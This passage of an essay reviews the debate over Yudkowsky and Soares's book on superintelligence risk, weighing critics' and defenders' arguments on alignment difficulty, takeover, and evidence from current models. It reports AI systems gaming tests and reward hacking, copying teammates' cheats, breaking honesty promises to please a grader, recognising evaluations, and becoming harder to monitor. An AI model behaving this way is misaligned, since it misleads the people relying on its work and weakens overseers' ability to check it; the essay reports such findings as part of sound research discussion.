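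Kraus makes a similar complaint about the Sable story. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no government has meaningful AI regulations. Intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks blame human hackers. Kraus finds these assumptions unrealistic even today, and seriously implausible in a world with AIs as capable as Sable.

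Defenders of the book doubt that alignment research can mature fast enough. One commenter on Shlegeris's review compared the field today to alchemy, and understood Shlegeris to hope that AI assistance will take it from there to the equivalent of a successful first moon landing in about three years. The commenter said this sounded very crazy at first and still seemed moderately crazy after some thought.

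Two other commenters there discussed what success would require. The first had never heard a remotely realistic account of it that did not involve people agreeing to hold off superintelligence for quite a while. The second described a plan in which the American government and the leading companies gain about two years. They would build AIs at the level of top human experts, keep them under tight control, use their labour to make AIs trustworthy and then let those AIs align their successors. The first replied that gaining several years already amounts to holding off. Both put the chance of a lead of more than a year at about 25%. The second also guessed that the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if there were no slowdown and only about 5% of effort went to alignment beyond what was commercially useful. Even in this more optimistic view, gradual progress helps mainly if people use it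 to slow down or to put much more effort into safety.

Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason to doubt that the lessons will carry over. In the book's online supplement, they say that an AI people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Kraus objects that they do not explain why the two regimes should be so sharply divided, and suspects that they assume a sudden rise in intelligence.

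They don't need that assumption, since an AI's behaviour can change suddenly while its abilities grow smoothly, as Yudkowsky argued in 2021. Earlier tests could then mislead people, provided the AI understood its situation and had goals that a takeover would serve. But this doesn't show that every method would fail, since a reliable way to detect those goals would work both before and after the AI became able to take over. One commenter who mostly defended the book thought a gradual approach would probably succeed if its supporters took the engineering problems seriously, but complained that most people cite gradual progress as a reason not to face those problems.

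### Certain death or serious risk

Collier told Harms that she would agree with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. She objects that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to establish the stronger claim that nothing anyone now plans to do can work.

Harms conceded that the book gives no argument that death is certain. He hoped it would persuade people that superintelligence is extremely dangerous and worth acting on, but he would "raise an eyebrow" at a reader who acquired Yudkowsky's level of confidence from it. He also rejected the defence that the book says only that people would die if they built a superintelligence with today's alignment techniques. He called this "dumb", because what matters is whether people will be good enough at alignment by the time they build one. He thinks it may be easy to predict that a godlike, misaligned AI would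 crush humanity, but not to predict the state of alignment science when someone first builds a superintelligence.

However, the book does include the limit that Harms dismissed. Kraus quotes its thesis, which covers a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. In his reply to Bentham's Bulldog, Harms also states the thesis as a claim about "modern methods", and he lists separately the claim that humanity will plausibly build superintelligence with something like them. Together these claims support a grave warning, but they don't show that death is certain, because the second is only "plausible".

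Yudkowsky defends his confidence with an analogy to chess. People can predict that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will beat a human even though they can't predict its moves. This gives good support to the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity. Collier's point about defences still applies, though, since Stockfish would lose to a decent player if it started without most of its pieces. The analogy doesn't support the claim that alignment will fail, because it assumes an opponent who is already trying to beat you.

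According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of an existential catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment. But he says Yudkowsky opposes giving such figures, partly because his own estimates have been very unstable. Harms and some others at MIRI are more optimistic.

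Harms says he, Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they have spent years looking for solutions and found none. A short introduction for the public cannot pass on that experience, and he thinks a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has made an error. He also says the book argues for a claim about the world, not about how sure readers should be, so inconclusive evidence is no reason to fault the claim. This is reasonable advice to readers, but Yudkowsky and Soares state their conclusion flatly and ask governments to act on it, so readers can fairly ask why they are so sure. Their failure to find a solution is evidence that the problem is hard, but Shlegeris, who used to work with them, has become less pessimistic.

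Bentham's Bulldog reached a much lower figure, about 2.6%, by multiplying the chances of five successive failures (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8). Harms objects that the stages overlap, so some reasons for hope count more than once. He also says that much of the hope that people will never build a superintelligence, or will ban it after a warning, is consistent with the book, which is about what happens if they do build it. Without the factors for those two stages (0.9 and 0.4), the blogger's numbers give 7.2%. Harms thinks that anyone who puts the risk from building superintelligence below 5% is overconfident or uninformed.

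In reply to Harms's concession, Collier argued that certainty and risk call for very different policies. If superintelligence will inevitably kill everyone, the only option is to make sure nobody builds it, but if it only might, people have to analyse the risks and consider how more advanced AIs will change the situation. Another commenter added that Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about a superintelligence built soon and without unprecedented preparation. Harms had similarly said that he understands them to believe a wiser and better-informed civilisation could and should build an aligned one.

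Supporting a halt does not require certainty of extinction, however. Bentham's Bulldog called even his own 2.6% estimate "totally fucking insane" and wanted the world to do much more to prevent a catastrophe. Collier's distinction matters more for partial measures. If better safeguards at AI companies could reduce the chance of extinction from 50% to 30%, they would be well worth having even without a treaty. If death were certain without a halt, the same safeguards would save nobody unless they helped bring about a halt.

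## What present AI systems show about the difficulty of alignment

How much people can learn before the critical attempt depends partly on what they have already learned from present AIs. In chapter two of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe AIs as "grown, not crafted" and argue that people cannot control or predict what such minds will want. Collier thinks the chapter proves less than it seems to, and she and Harms disagree about most of the examples of misbehaviour in real chatbots.

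### Goals that nobody chose

AIs are "grown" in the sense that gradient descent produces mechanisms no one designed. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online *Resources for Chapter 2* that such systems violate many of the usual assumptions about human inventions.

The argument that AIs will end up with alien goals depends on a limit of training. Training rewards what an AI does, and several different goals can lead it to do the same thing on every training example. Its developers cannot tell from its behaviour which goal they have produced, and those goals may lead to very different actions once circumstances change. Human evolution is the standard analogy. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but it produced humans who enjoy food and sex for their own sake and who invented condoms so they could have sex without having children.

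In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris calls the book's treatment of this analogy excellent, though he thinks it leaves out several differences between AI training and evolution. Any successful alignment method would have to exploit at least one of those differences.

### Collier's dilemma

Collier points out that in 2006, when Yudkowsky assumed programmers would craft AIs by hand, he already expected the AIs to have alien values. By her account, he thought an intelligence explosion would warp whatever values the programmers put in. If that is still the argument, the danger comes from superintelligence itself, and a chapter about how companies build today's AIs adds little. If the way people build AIs matters, the complete change of method since then should have changed the conclusion.

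In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms says that, as far as he remembers, this was never the argument. The argument he remembers is simpler, that nobody knew how to write the right values into an AI, or a procedure that would arrive at them. MIRI did some work on how values might drift when an AI modifies itself, but Harms recalls no time when Yudkowsky was optimistic about hand-coded values or when drift was his only concern.

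Yudkowsky's own text from that year mostly supports Harms. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), he rejects the claim that a friendly AI is impossible because any sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its code and break its constraints. He argues that an AI that can change its goals need not want to, just as he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder. He does worry that an AI could change its goals by mistake, and suggests that it might prevent this by proving each change correct, as engineers do with computer chips.

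Yudkowsky also considers trained AIs in the paper, not only hand-built ones. He criticises a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then to make the result the innate goal of more intelligent machines. A weak AI of this kind can get smiling faces only by doing what people want, but a superintelligent one, with the same goal and more options, might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. Chapter two of the book makes a similar argument nineteen years later. Collier may have had other texts in mind, but her summary does not fit this paper.

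She adds that Soares still held the old view in 2022, probably referring to *A central AI alignment problem*. In it, Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities start to work far outside its training conditions but its alignment does not. From the outside, this would look much like a sudden change of values, but Soares describes it as the moment when people discover that the alignment was shallow all along. He says he is not talking about recursive self-improvement, although that is one way it could happen.

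A LessWrong commenter gave a fuller answer to the dilemma by separating two problems. The older one is whether a mind's goals stay the same as it reflects on its own thinking and learns to think better. People routinely reflect and improve in this way, so the problem does not depend on an intelligence explosion. MIRI hoped for a time that careful design could solve it. The newer problem is that training may instil the wrong goals to begin with. The commenter thought this was almost unavoidable when AIs are grown, and noted that the older problem remains. On this account, the shift from designing AIs to growing them did matter, and it made Yudkowsky more pessimistic. The commenter remembered him saying roughly this but could not find the remark.

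If the commenter is right, Yudkowsky did respond to the evidence. But if the way people grow AIs can make the outlook worse, it might also make it better. Collier points out that the most capable AIs learn from human writing, which carries human values and habits of thought. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes a similar view from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from this first stage of training. That makes wholly alien goals less likely, but it is only partly reassuring, since human writing also contains plenty of deceit and ambition.

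### Sydney and sycophancy

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Bing's Sydney as an example of an AI growing into an alien shape. In early 2023 Sydney tried to break up Kevin Roose's marriage and, in Collier's words, flew into a "jealous rage" when that failed. Collier replies that jealousy is hardly an alien motive. Even if it were, she says, current techniques deal with the problem reasonably well. She points out that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when she wrote, and that such open hostility was "vanishingly rare".

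Harms would not call Sydney's behaviour human, and he asks whether Collier really thinks she knows its motives. He is not sure it makes sense to call Sydney an agent. His doubt is reasonable, but it weakens the book's argument as much as Collier's. If nobody knows what motivated Sydney, Yudkowsky and Soares cannot use its behaviour as evidence of alien motives either.

Harms also denies that present alignment techniques work well. He cites the "Mecha Hitler" episode, when xAI's chatbot Grok adopted that name, as well as chatbots that seem to feed users' delusions and coding models that quietly disable the tests they are supposed to pass. He goes too far, however, in answering Collier's complaint that the book never mentions "the well-known fact that present solutions exist". He replies that it is not a well-known fact that researchers have solved alignment for present models, and offers to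 bet on a survey of alignment researchers.

A commenter objected that Collier had claimed only that solutions to behaviour like Sydney's work reasonably well. Harms agreed and said he regretted his snark. The commenter suggested that a better reply would be that the same techniques still fail badly elsewhere. Another reader reported that in a typical half hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model ignored clear instructions several times to produce code that passed only on a technicality. Collier doubts that methods that worked on a 2023 chatbot will scale to much more capable systems, so the two sides are closer here than the original exchange suggests.

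They are further apart on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Collier finds its cause easy to understand, because flattery keeps people engaged and engagement makes money. A MIRI employee who had studied the subject for some months, commenting in a personal capacity, thought nobody knew enough to say so. The leading hypothesis was that models learn to flatter because human raters like it. The commenter checked this against probably the best paper on the subject, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023).

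Sharma and colleagues had used a preference model, a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. If the hypothesis were right, choosing answers that the preference model scored highly should have produced more sycophancy. By the commenter's reading, this increased only one of three kinds. Two of three kinds increased during training on such scores, but sycophancy was already substantial when that training began. The commenter concluded only that the hypothesis was too uncertain to support conclusions about superintelligence, not that it was false. Those models are now old, but it still matters that a commercial motive can explain why a company tolerates flattery without explaining what happens inside the model.

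### Whether the failures were hard to prevent

In the comments, Collier and one of the book's defenders argued about the reasons for past failures. The defender blamed the difficulty of the problem, since many very capable people had worked on it for years. Collier could think of few cases in which people had failed because a problem was technically too hard. She said that developers had fixed Sydney, and that a little work with existing techniques would probably fix most other faults too, because models differed so much in them. She thought the past gave good reason to believe that people had little to fear technically but would "manage to screw things up anyway" through power-seeking or laziness.

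Another commenter offered reward hacking as a counterexample. An AI hacks its reward when it satisfies the literal terms of a training or test objective while defeating its purpose, for example by writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. OpenAI's o3 and two of Anthropic's Claude models had this problem so badly that customers lost money or time. The companies knew about it before release but could not fix it soon enough. The commenter did not call the problem extremely hard, and expected it to mostly improve before AIs became superhuman. But preventing every fault of this general kind before each release might be extremely hard. Collier answered that companies could solve reward hacking if they tried, but that they were not making it a priority.

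Soares also blames neglect, but of a different kind. He says it is "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because he thinks alignment is extraordinarily difficult technically. He thinks it is a normal scientific problem, made harder because people must master it before they have worked with general intelligences for long. He despairs because almost nobody works on the parts he considers central. Collier's examples concern companies that leave known faults unrepaired. Her argument does not show that anyone is making progress on the parts Soares considers central.

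*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that neglect and difficulty overlap. It attributes the misbehaviour mainly to poor incentives in reinforcement learning, in which an AI attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The scores are least reliable on tasks that are hard to check. In practice, character training and other known remedies do not make up for this. The post does not attribute the behaviour to coherent misaligned goals, but it still predicts a catastrophe if nobody solves the problem.

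AI systems were still reward hacking in November 2026. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

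Catching cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

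Harms can argue from this that a model's good behaviour in one setting may be a poor guide to its behaviour in the next, even when the rules and the model stay the same. Collier can point to Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. If one company can build a model that resists cheating, others presumably could too, which fits her view that the problem is priorities. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and notes that in another study the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

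### Alchemists

In chapter eleven of the book, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", Yudkowsky and Soares write that optimistic AI researchers sound like alchemists announcing grand principles for turning lead into gold. Collier objects in a footnote that real alchemical texts are painfully specific, and that Isaac Newton the alchemist sounds much like Isaac Newton the physicist. Harms replies that the comparison is not about tone. He says alchemists knew particular processes but not general principles, and that this often led to hubris. Collier responds that alchemists were often the same people as the natural scientists of their day, were also interested in general principles, and as far as she knows were no more hubristic than their contemporaries. She adds that they sound nothing like Elon Musk or Sam Altman.

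Collier has the stronger argument about the history of alchemy. But Harms's version of the comparison also makes the claim that AI researchers can often change what a model does without understanding why the change works, and that claim doesn't depend on what alchemists were like. The commenter who made the same comparison under Shlegeris's review had read or skimmed nearly every AI safety paper from 2024 and found no principled understanding of anything in the field.

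Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, is the most direct attempt to supply that understanding. Collier claims that Yudkowsky and Soares think present systems can teach people nothing, but Harms points out that they call interpretability researchers "heroes". In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team was turning from complete explanations of neural networks, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Anthropic's monitors already included tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team did not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. The lack of a complete explanation favours Yudkowsky and Soares, while the monitors favour Collier because they came from studying present models and are already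 in use.

### What good behaviour leaves open

If a grader, the automated process that scores an AI during training, rewards honesty, then a model that values honesty and a model that pursues only a high score will both tell the truth. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, took early and late versions of o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. These taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other the reverse.

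Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The researchers also tested trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or the leadership, while the relative influence of the other parties changed comparatively little.

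This supports the central claim of chapter two more directly than Sydney did. Training strengthened a disposition the developers did not intend, and an ordinary honesty test could have missed it. But wanting a good mark is not an alien motive, and researchers found it by studying a model too weak to take over the world, as Collier would hope. Højmark and colleagues also did not test whether companies' usual safety training would have removed the disposition.

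It would have been simpler to state the grader's preference in the instructions, but the researchers avoided this because a capable model may recognise the test. In one example they selected, GPT-5.5 recognised it and sided with the user. Reading a model's written reasoning does not fully solve the problem either, since a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

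Someone can therefore think well of present models and still worry about later ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" despite its title. Soares went further in 2022 and listed good news that would not reassure him, such as language models learning to answer moral questions as well as they answer others. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might AIs that passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he could only hope to recognise those thresholds when he saw them.

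Collier calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Some selectivity is justified. Good behaviour is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because a model that seeks approval will behave well whenever it expects a grader to reward it for doing so. But Soares's thresholds are too vague for anyone else to tell what a present or future model would have to do to count as evidence against his view.
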